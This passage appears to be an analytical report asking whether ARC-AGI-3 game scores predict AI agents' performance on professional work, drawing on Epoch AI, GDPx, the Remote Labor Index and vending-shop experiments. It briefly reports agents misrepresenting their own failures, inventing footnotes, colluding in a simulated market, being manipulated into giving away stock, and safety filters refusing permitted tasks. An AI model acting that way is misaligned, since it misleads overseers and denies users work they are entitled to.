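We can estimate how much special preparation would weaken a score's predictive value. Suppose it adds an amount $P$ to a model's game score, unrelated to the model's other abilities. If $G$ is the score without preparation and $r_0$ its correlation with work performance, the correlation becomes

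$$r = \frac{r_0}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{Var}(P)/\mathrm{Var}(G)}}$$

If the points added by preparation vary between models as much as the unprepared scores do, a correlation of 0.7 falls to 0.49. If every developer's preparation adds the same 20 points, the correlation doesn't change. Scores would then still rank models as well as before, but a high score would be weaker evidence that an agent is useful.

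ARC Prize makes the held-out games unlike the public ones so that practicing variations of the public games helps less. It also publishes far fewer examples than it did for ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one. ARC-AGI-3 has fewer than one public game for every four held-out ones.

This makes preparation harder but doesn't prevent it. All the games use the same grid and small set of controls and start with an easy level, and ARC Prize has published its design rules. A developer could use those rules to create thousands of new games without copying any public one. Sokoban training nearly doubled a small model's Tetris score, so practice can carry over between games with quite different mechanics. A model trained on thousands of invented games might become good at exploring new ones, which is what ARC Prize wants to measure, without getting any better at fixing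 software.

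## The same models on games and on professional tasks

Experiments on small models are only weak evidence of how the best commercial agents will do at work. Several models have scores on both ARC-AGI-3 and work benchmarks, so we can compare their results directly. The most realistic of these work benchmarks comes from Epoch AI, which tried to hand some of its own staff's work to AI.

### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

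The Epoch Automation Reports, published in October 2026, test agents on work that Epoch AI does regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of the six models tested got roughly the context a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. Each had one attempt at each task, without human help.

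Epoch AI graded the results itself, using a rubric of the requirements it sets for employees, on which 100% means it would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every task if an employee had submitted it.

A score of 65% means that the agent met 65% of the requirements, not that 65% of its tasks were acceptable. Suppose a rubric has 20 requirements and an agent has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. If the chance for each requirement rises to 95%, it will meet all 20 in 36% of attempts, and at 99%, in 82%. Real requirements are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task will miss many of them at once. Still,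 an agent's average score can rise a long way while people still need to check its work.

Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the benchmark because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping the task makes the headline result look a little worse, because Fable 5.1 would probably have had one success if it had been included.

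The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow, but it made a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to see the point, while Epoch AI's designer made a simple one.

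Astra's mistake is more worrying than the ugly chart because a busy manager might not notice it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise," found a similar weakness in longer research projects. Owen and Bye asked agents to discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars of computing time.

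The failures had been cruder in February. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an attempt to automate three tasks with older models. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but the copy's predictions were badly wrong. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a publishing tool and invented the footnotes. By October, agents could do much more of the work, but someone still had to find the errors.

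Epoch AI tested six models again in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each lead ARC-AGI-3 in one of its two official setups. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

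This is strong evidence against the high-score reading, at least for this employer. Astra's success extended beyond colored grids. In the newsletter that announced the work results, Mantell and Stewart reported that Astra won 98% of its runs at the base difficulty of Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. It won only 17% of runs at the hardest difficulty, where top human players win an estimated 85%. The agent has to click on the right parts of the screen and play for long stretches by itself, so Epoch AI suggested that agents that play it well might be better prepared for computer-based work. They may be, but Astra still fell short on all 11 tasks.

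Epoch AI is a single research organization, and 11 tasks are a small sample. Its standards are also demanding, and many customers would accept a cluttered chart that it would not. Epoch AI's staff had a personal stake because they were judging how well a machine could do their own jobs, though they are probably the best judges of what they would publish.

### GDPx and the dispute over software engineering

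GDPx covers more kinds of work. It comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, and has 206 tasks in 11 fields:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- biology
- AI alignment and AI systems that improve themselves

SemiAnalysis made the GDPx tasks with 14 outside data suppliers. It left out industries such as government and real estate because it wanted to test work where it expects the most expensive models to matter most. GDPx therefore isn't a sample of the whole economy, and several of its fields involve building computers or AI.

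*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9%. The 2.9-point gap between the top two equals about six tasks. If every task were graded only as pass or fail, the uncertainty in that gap would be around seven points either way, so the order of the top two could be luck.

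Safety filters also lower some scores, because they sometimes stop models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking that excludes those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. OpenAI leads both. The first ranking seems more relevant to buyers, because they don't get the work when an agent refuses a task it could do.

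GPT-6.2 Astra leads overall, but the article's subtitle calls it "bad at SWE" (software engineering). GDPx averages about 19 tasks per field, too few to judge a model's ability in any one field without other evidence.

SemiAnalysis benefits commercially if readers believe that GDPx is harder and more revealing than its rivals. It reserves part of its analysis for paying subscribers, and the article advertises jobs for people who want to make the next version "the world's best benchmark." This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its claims about other benchmarks, but it doesn't obviously favor OpenAI or Anthropic.

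Epoch AI found a similar weakness in the earlier GPT-6 Astra by calculating its Capabilities Index separately for different subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra's math score of 170 was a record. By late October, Epoch AI's overall scores had changed to 169 for Astra and 166 for Fable 5.1, so a difference of two or three points on this index shouldn't carry much weight.

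In OpenAI's launch results, however, Astra leads on all five coding tests that have scores for both models, by 0.9 to 6.7 points. OpenAI designed one of these tests. On two others, it gave Astra an additional instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files, though it says it did not tune the instruction for the test. Epoch AI doesn't sell a competing model and its index combines more tests, so its ranking is probably more reliable. The two models seem close enough that the choice of tests determines which one leads.

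Astra can also be very useful to programmers without being the best. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used over 20 billion tokens of Astra before launch and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer. The testers' projects included replacements for four software services they had been paying for, which is some indication of economic value. But this is much weaker evidence than a graded test, because OpenAI had given the testers generous access, and they chose the projects and judged the results themselves.

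Fable 5.1 has no official ARC-AGI-3 score, so we can't tell from Epoch AI's software result whether the model that was better at games was worse at programming.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents on tasks in ordinary computer programs, the score rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

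Each test used the same setup for both models. Both game scores come from the semi-private games at maximum reasoning effort, which Zeng and colleagues confirm for Sol. Both OSWorld scores come from the subset of tasks that work without internet access, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The times come from simulations, so real users' waits may be longer or shorter.

The setups probably differ between the tests. OpenAI ran its own models on OSWorld in its research environment or through its own interface, which can keep private reasoning, so the provider adapter may be the better match for the OSWorld setup. Sol's results on the public games suggest it would score about 22% with the adapter. If so, the game score rose from about 22% to 99.9%, which makes the contrast with OSWorld even larger.

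Much of the contrast comes from how the tests award points. ARC Prize squares action efficiency, so an agent that completed every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of moves would score about 7.8%. If it cut that to 1.26 times the baseline, it would score about 62.7%. OSWorld's score doesn't include speed at all. Suppose we took 40 minutes as the baseline and multiplied each OSWorld score by the square of the baseline time divided by the time taken:

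$$65.7\% \times \left(\frac{40}{75}\right)^2 \approx 18.7\%$$

Astra would keep its 72.6%, since it took 40 minutes. The rise from 19% to 73% would then be similar to the rise from 8% to 63% in the games. This calculation is rough because it uses average times rather than the time for each task, and it counts minutes rather than moves. But it shows how a scoring rule can make the same improvement look small or very large.

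The effect of a capability gain also depends on the starting score. On the S-shaped curve behind Epoch AI's index, a gain raises a score most around 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. Comparing odds, the score divided by its distance from 100%, corrects for this. Astra's odds are about 20 times Sol's on ARC-AGI-3 and 1.4 times Sol's on OSWorld. If a single underlying capability explained both differences, the logarithms of these ratios would imply that ARC-AGI-3 responds to it about nine times as strongly as OSWorld.

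Lee's article puts Astra four index points above Sol. At that rate, ARC-AGI-3 scores would go from 5% to 95% over about eight index points, or roughly seven months at the recent pace. The same rise on OSWorld would take about 73 points, or five years. The OSWorld forecast is hard to believe, which suggests that explaining scores with one curve and one capability is too simple. Even so, models can go from failing a test to solving it within months without anything similar happening in most jobs.

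OSWorld may also be an unrepresentative choice. OpenAI reported results for the same two models on many other tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 |
| OpenAI's data-science tasks | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 |
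| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 6.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 59.3% | 5.7 |
| OpenAI's design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSWE | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 |

Astra improved on every test here, but by very different amounts. A buyer who saw only the jump on ARC-AGI-3 could have guessed that Astra would be better at most things, but not that the improvement would be large for scientific computing and tiny for design. Sol's high score explains the small gain on DeepSWE, but not the one in design, where Sol had plenty of room to improve.

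### Whether the better player is the better worker

Checking whether games and professional tasks rank models similarly requires several models with scores on both. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, another work benchmark, includes 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which agents have to find problems that the client may have overlooked. An attempt passes only if it satisfies at least 95% of the rubric, and the best model passes 10.8% of the time. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it benefits when a test exposes gaps in their models.

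This pass rate can't be compared with Epoch AI's 65% either. If a rubric had 20 independent items, an agent that met 82% of them on average would pass Surge AI's threshold on only about 10% of attempts.

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the setup. The table shows these scores next to the known standard scores. The months in the first column refer to the game results.

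| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, listed | OSWorld 2.0 (Sept.) | Epoch Automation Reports | GDPx (Nov.) | DAYJOB: Tax (fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 7.8% | 65.7% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | 30.2% | 70.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (Sept.) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 72.6% | 65% (Oct.) | – | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | – | 65% (Oct.) | – | 9.6% |
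| Grok 4.7 (Sept.) | – | 10.1% | – | – | – | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Sept.) | – | 72.4% | – | – | – | 10.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Sept.) | – | 96.4% | – | – | – | 4.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Nov.) | – | 99.1% | – | – | 10.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Nov.) | 81.2% | 97.7% | – | Below standard (Nov.) | 16.4% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Nov.) | 70.3% | 100% | – | Below standard (Nov.) | 19.3% | – |

The best evidence that game rankings carry over to other tasks comes from Sol, Opus 5 and Astra, which rank in the same order on OSWorld as on the games. OpenAI reported results for all three on 11 tests of computer use, professional tasks and coding, and they rank in this order on seven. On any single test, this order would occur by chance one time in six. But the companies also released the models in this order, so release dates predict it just as well.

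Comparisons between models released at about the same time are more informative, and they give less support to the idea that games rank models in the same order as professional tasks. Grok 4.7 came out almost three weeks after Astra and scored about 10% on the games, far below Astra in either setup. On the tax assignments, Grok 4.7 passed 5.0% of attempts and Astra passed 4.8%. The game scores listed for Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are dated one day apart. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24 points higher on the games, but Sonnet 5.5 passed more than twice as many tax attempts.

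For the four models with both scores, the rank correlation between games and tax work is −0.6. Chance alone would produce a correlation that low or lower about one time in five. The result also depends on the setup. If Sonnet 5.5's 72.4% came from the standard setup, it would beat Astra's 62.7% on that setup. The order would then be Sonnet, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, and the correlation would rise to +0.4. Which developer made the model may matter more than game skill, since the three best tax scores all belong to Claude models.

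The ranking of November's two leading models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, also depends on the setup. Fable 5.2's listed score of 97.7% is so far above its standard score that it almost certainly came from the adapter, so Astra leads with the adapter and Fable leads in the standard setup. Astra's lead on GDPx matches only the adapter ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon's listed score is also higher than Fable's, though by too little to mean much, and Gemini did considerably worse on GDPx.

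Even an accurate ranking might not matter to many buyers. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recommends Fable 5.2 for work that is unusually hard, complex or long, but says that for most purposes it won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5.

The table has only three models with both standard game scores and OSWorld scores, four with listed game scores and tax scores, and three with listed game scores and GDPx scores. Some of the most useful comparisons are missing. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, but ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for that model.

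A fair test would run perhaps 20 models, released within a few months of each other, in the same setup on new games and several kinds of work. With 20 models, a rank correlation of about 0.45 would be statistically significant. To show that game scores add information, researchers would also have to find that the correlation holds after controlling for release date and general capability. If pairs like Grok 4.7 and Astra kept performing equally well in other jobs despite a huge gap in their game scores, that would be strong evidence against the view that game scores rank models by their usefulness at work.

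## Whether game scores rose before agents became useful

If game scores are a sign of useful agents, they should rise before agents succeed at paid work, or at least at the same time. Economists call a statistic a leading indicator if it moves before the thing it forecasts, as building permits do before construction, and a coincident indicator if the two move together. A coincident indicator can still be helpful, but it doesn't give advance warning.

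### ARC Prize's earlier puzzles

When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize said its previous benchmarks had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents." Those benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), are not interactive. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. On average, people solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in about five minutes.

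The claim holds up better for reasoning models than for coding agents. Between 2019 and 2024, language models grew far larger and scored higher on most exams, but they still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on it, or 87.5% with much more computing power. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models that answer without reasoning first were still doing badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. ARC-AGI-1 therefore distinguished a new method from a bigger version of the old one more clearly than ordinary exams did.

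Reasoning models raised scores on math tests, however, about three months before they clearly raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult high-school math exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. ARC Prize published its results for o1-preview on September 13 and found it about as accurate on ARC-AGI-1 as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The o3 score came out four months before the public could use o3, but OpenAI announced large gains in math and programming on the same day.

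ARC-AGI-1 scores could also rise without useful agents following. Before o3, a 2024 competition entry had reached 53.5% by training a model further on each puzzle's examples. The method was a research advance, but it didn't produce an agent that anyone could pay to do work.

The order of events for coding agents is less favorable to ARC Prize. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 launched with reasoning models scoring in the single digits. By December 5, 2025, according to ARC Prize, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, and Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro, had reached 54%. Anthropic said Claude Code had already reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in November. ARC-AGI-2 scores and Claude Code's revenue grew during the same months, so the benchmark was at best a coincident indicator.

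*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop, in which a system keeps revising its solution to a task, the defining theme of 2025. Coding agents similarly write something, run it and revise it. But the paper appeared in January 2026, when both trends were already visible.

ARC Prize stated part of its case in advance. Chollet's 2019 paper argued that a system can gain skill at a task through enough data and practice, and ARC-AGI-1 was meant to prevent that. For five years, scaling up ordinary language models did little to raise their scores on it. But *ARC-AGI-3* makes its claim about coding agents retrospectively, in April 2026, and cites no earlier forecast that rising puzzle scores would mean useful coding agents. AI has had so many breakthroughs since 2024 that almost any jump in a score will fall close to one.

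### Useful agents with scores under 1%

The ARC-AGI-3 scores are harder to reconcile with the claim, because programming agents succeeded commercially before game scores were high. In March 2026, the best models scored 0.5% or less, although Claude Code and Codex were already selling well. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a "global recognition" that agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

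In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem about networks, and had finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI blamed the harness, which explains part of the low score.

Programming and mathematics are unusually favorable to AI, so a fair test of the dates needs a broader measure of paid work.

### The Remote Labor Index

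The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a work benchmark of 240 freelance projects. Most are samples of past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. They include product models, floor plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median time a professional took to complete a project was 11.5 hours and the median cost was $200. The means were 28.9 hours and $633.

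Each project has a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The agent gets only the brief and the files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is

$$\text{automation rate} = \frac{\text{projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good as the professional's}}{\text{all projects judged}}$$

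Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

This measure is demanding because an animation that needs ten minutes of repairs counts the same as an empty file. A low automation rate therefore doesn't mean that agents are useless as assistants. The RLI also excludes projects that involve talking to clients, and work such as back-end programming that judges can't easily inspect on its web platform. Back-end programming is among the work agents do best, so they were probably useful in the software market before the RLI showed it.

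The judges reportedly agree more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on the rare successes. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would still agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly every project.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Scale Labs co-developed the benchmark, and its leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, attributes 45.6% of failures to poor quality and 35.7% to incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Some projects failed for more than one reason. The successful projects were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

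The best rate was only 4.2% before the July 2026 update, when Claude Fable 5 raised it to about 16%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% on July 6. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had only 218 of Fable 5's projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before it could attempt the rest. If it had failed all the missing ones, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current figure is 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects.

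Some of this rise came from a more generous setup. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, and $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run. Agents also had a desktop with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the money ran out. Nobody has published a result for Fable 5 in the original setup, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the model.

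The agents' success rate was about the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken a person longer. They still could not do some quick jobs, including transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game.

### The two series side by side

The table combines the best RLI results with the best game scores that ARC Prize had verified. The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the late July score from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and most of the other dates from its results page.

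| Date | Best ARC-AGI-3 score | Best RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full benchmark not yet released | 2.5% (Manus) |
| March 25, 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | Between 2.5% and 4.2% |
| June 1 | 1.5% (Claude Opus 4.8) | At most 4.2% |
| July 6 | 1.5% | 16.1%, later 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| July 9 | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 15.8% |
| July 24 | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5) | 15.8% |
| Early September | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapter (GPT-6 Astra) | No newer result found |
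| Mid-November | About 80% standard (Claude Fable 5.2), 100% adapter (GPT-6.2 Astra) | No newer result found |

When the automation rate for freelance work reached 16%, the best ARC-AGI-3 score was still 1.5%. That score rose to about 8% three days later and to 30% before the end of the month. A gap of a few days or weeks doesn't mean much, since it depends on when companies release models and how long testers take. Fable 5, the model that did the freelance work, also has no ARC-AGI-3 score and might have scored well above 1.5%.

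Three models with scores on both tests give firmer evidence:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 8.3% |

The automation rate doubled between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, while the game score rose by one percentage point. Opus 4.8 completed about 20 freelance projects to a professional standard even though it could barely play the games.

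However, the dates partly reflect the harnesses each organization allowed. The RLI update gave each model the best publicly available tools, while ARC Prize's standard setup gave it almost none. With the elaborate harness that Courtis and colleagues built, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored about 80% on the public games. If ARC Prize had provided as much tooling as the RLI's testers did, the game scores might well have risen first.

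Scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose sharply in late 2025, about seven months before the RLI automation rate did. That would fit ARC-AGI-2 being a leading indicator, but so would a rise in any other benchmark in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro fits less well, because it was the model underneath Poetiq's 54% on ARC-AGI-2 but completed only three of the RLI's freelance projects (1.25%).

### What happened after September

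If high game scores caused or predicted a leap in useful work, the automation rate should have jumped once Astra scored almost perfectly on the games. The latest automation rate found is still Fable 5's 15.8%, from the late-July leaderboard. No rate was found for Astra or any later model, so it is unclear whether a jump occurred.

Human judging makes such updates slow. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the judges with an AI agent, but the agent gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while people gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are bad at operating that kind of software. The AI judge still ranked the models well (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it could help show whether Astra beats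 Fable 5, but not how many projects Astra can finish.

OpenAI's launch results offer a rough substitute because they include Fable 5, the RLI leader:

| Test | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's design tasks | 35.8% | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| OpenAI's data-science tasks | 34.7% | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| AutomationBench | 17.4% | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra beats Fable 5 on all three, so it would probably exceed 15.8% on the RLI. But the RLI contains a lot of design work, and Sol already had most of Astra's advantage in design when Sol's game score was 7.8%. These results give little reason to expect the automation rate to jump as much as the game scores did. The Epoch Automation Reports don't suggest such a jump either, since Astra's work fell short on every task in October.

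### What a low score can still mean

Agents sold well for programming and did some professional freelance work while their game scores were close to zero, so a low game score does not by itself rule out economic usefulness.

ARC Prize replies that the coding agents worked in a familiar field with checkable answers, so unfamiliar games could reveal a weakness that doesn't show up in programming. This argument is worth taking seriously, partly because *ARC-AGI-3* made it in April, before scores on the RLI rose sharply.

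But the games test only half of it. They are unfamiliar, but their answers can be checked, because the agent gets a definite signal when it completes a level. The RLI is nearly the opposite, since no program can verify that a client will like a logo, but models have seen plenty of logos. Agents completed some RLI projects, which suggests that useful work is possible without an exact check, though they failed most of them.

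The RLI doesn't measure how agents do in unfamiliar settings. Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. They expect progress on such benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but say even high scores would not mean agents can take over whole professions.

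Better evidence would come from work whose rules an agent has to discover, such as using a company's private software without a manual. Independent raters would label each task as familiar or unfamiliar before any agent attempted it. Otherwise, people could call any job that AI automates "familiar" after the fact. Researchers could then test two models with very different game scores but fairly similar general ability, such as Sol and Astra, and calculate

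$$D = (\text{Astra} - \text{Sol})_{\text{unfamiliar}} - (\text{Astra} - \text{Sol})_{\text{familiar}}$$

where each name stands for that model's automation rate on that group of tasks. A clearly positive $D$ would support ARC Prize's reply, because the better game player would have its largest advantage where the work was unfamiliar. If $D$ were close to zero, a low game score would not be a special warning about unfamiliar work.

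The experiment would need more than the RLI's 240 projects to detect a modest effect. With 120 projects in each group and automation rates around 15%, $D$ would have to be about 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, or somewhat less because both models attempt the same projects.

Until somebody runs such a test, employers may find a different prediction more practical. *ARC-AGI-3* also predicts that automation will spread first to fields where companies can profitably assemble the data, computing power and labor. If so, employers who want to know which jobs will be automated next would learn more from looking at which fields AI developers are buying training data for than from the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

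## What paid work requires that the games leave out

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, but Epoch AI would not have accepted its work on any of 11 office tasks. One likely reason is that jobs involve difficulties that ARC Prize left out of the games, mostly on purpose.

### A game and a job, feature by feature

| Feature | ARC-AGI-3 game | Typical paid job |
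|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed by the designers and hidden from the player | Stated by a manager or client, often vaguely |
| Sign of success | Immediate, because the level ends | Often late, disputed or missing |
| Background knowledge | Almost none, with no words or cultural symbols | A lot, about the trade and the particular employer |
| Other people | None | Clients, colleagues and rivals, who all react |
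| Mistakes | The player can restart the level, and some games have an undo | Some are permanent |
| Time | About 20 minutes at most for a person, and the game waits for each move | Hours to years, while the situation changes |

The games are harder than a job in some ways. A new employee is usually told what the work is for, gets some documentation and can ask a colleague, while an ARC-AGI-3 player has to figure everything out alone. Prior knowledge also helps very little in the games, but a language model trained on thousands of contracts can use that knowledge to draft another.

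A stated goal can leave tradeoffs unresolved. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2026) gives the example of a manager who assigns tasks to workers and has to trade efficiency against equality. The right balance depends on what the manager cares about, so exploring the workplace more thoroughly won't reveal it.

Documentation also leaves a lot out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, compared how long its staff and outside contractors took to fix problems in METR's software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contractors, though skilled professionals, took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix, adding simple comments to ten files, took a staff member about five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. The AI models of the time failed it in all 30 attempts.

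This example partly supports using the games to predict performance at work, because an agent that picks up unfamiliar rules quickly should also pick up an employer's habits quickly. But an ARC-AGI-3 player can discover every rule by pressing buttons. Many of an employer's rules are known only to the people who work there, so the agent has to know whom to ask.

### A simulated year of selling snacks

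Running a small shop is a good test case because Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, has had agents do it both in simulation and in reality. In the simulation, an agent manages a vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version also includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs.

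Vending-Bench has several features of a job that ARC-AGI-3 lacks. Other parties respond to what the agent does, a bad order can hurt the agent's results months later, and the agent has to stay organized over millions of tokens. However, the agent still has a single numerical goal and knows what that goal is.

In July 2026, Andon Labs published results from a competitive version in which three models ran competing vending machines on the same busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. That is roughly 18% of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make in a year. The comparison is rough because the estimate is for the standard version, where the agent has no AI rivals to undercut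 it.

The $63,000 is also an estimate, and nobody knows the best possible result. Fish and colleagues avoided this problem by building simpler business tasks. In one, an agent sets prices for 100 periods and has to learn by experimenting how demand responds. Because the researchers wrote the demand formula, they can calculate the best price in every period and see how far the agent fell short. Newer models generally did better on this task and on two others, in purchasing and scheduling. These tasks resemble ARC-AGI-3 more than they resemble a real shop, since the agent has to discover hidden rules that somebody wrote.

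### A real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had already put a Claude model in charge of a small, real vending business. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could research suppliers, handle requests, set prices and manage stock. The first phase lost money because the model made mistakes and customers exploited its discounts. The second phase went better, but Anthropic had introduced a newer model and new instructions, tools and roles at the same time, so we can't tell which of them helped.

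Another of these machines went bankrupt in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. Reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In spring 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a full shop in San Francisco, with an agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna got $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It chooses the products and prices, deals with suppliers and hires staff. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

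Luna hired people successfully, but it also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, most famously for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Andon Labs' Backlund says in *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* that Luna can do each task "individually" but may lack something more strategic. The shop had taken in only $2,000 early on, and when a reporter visited in September, it had no customers and was losing money fast.

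Some of these failures could have shown up in the simulation. An agent that orders too many candles would also order too many crisps, and its balance would suffer. Others could not:

- **Managing people.** A vending machine has no employees. When one of Luna's workers had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna had forgotten the lateness policy that it had written itself, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports.
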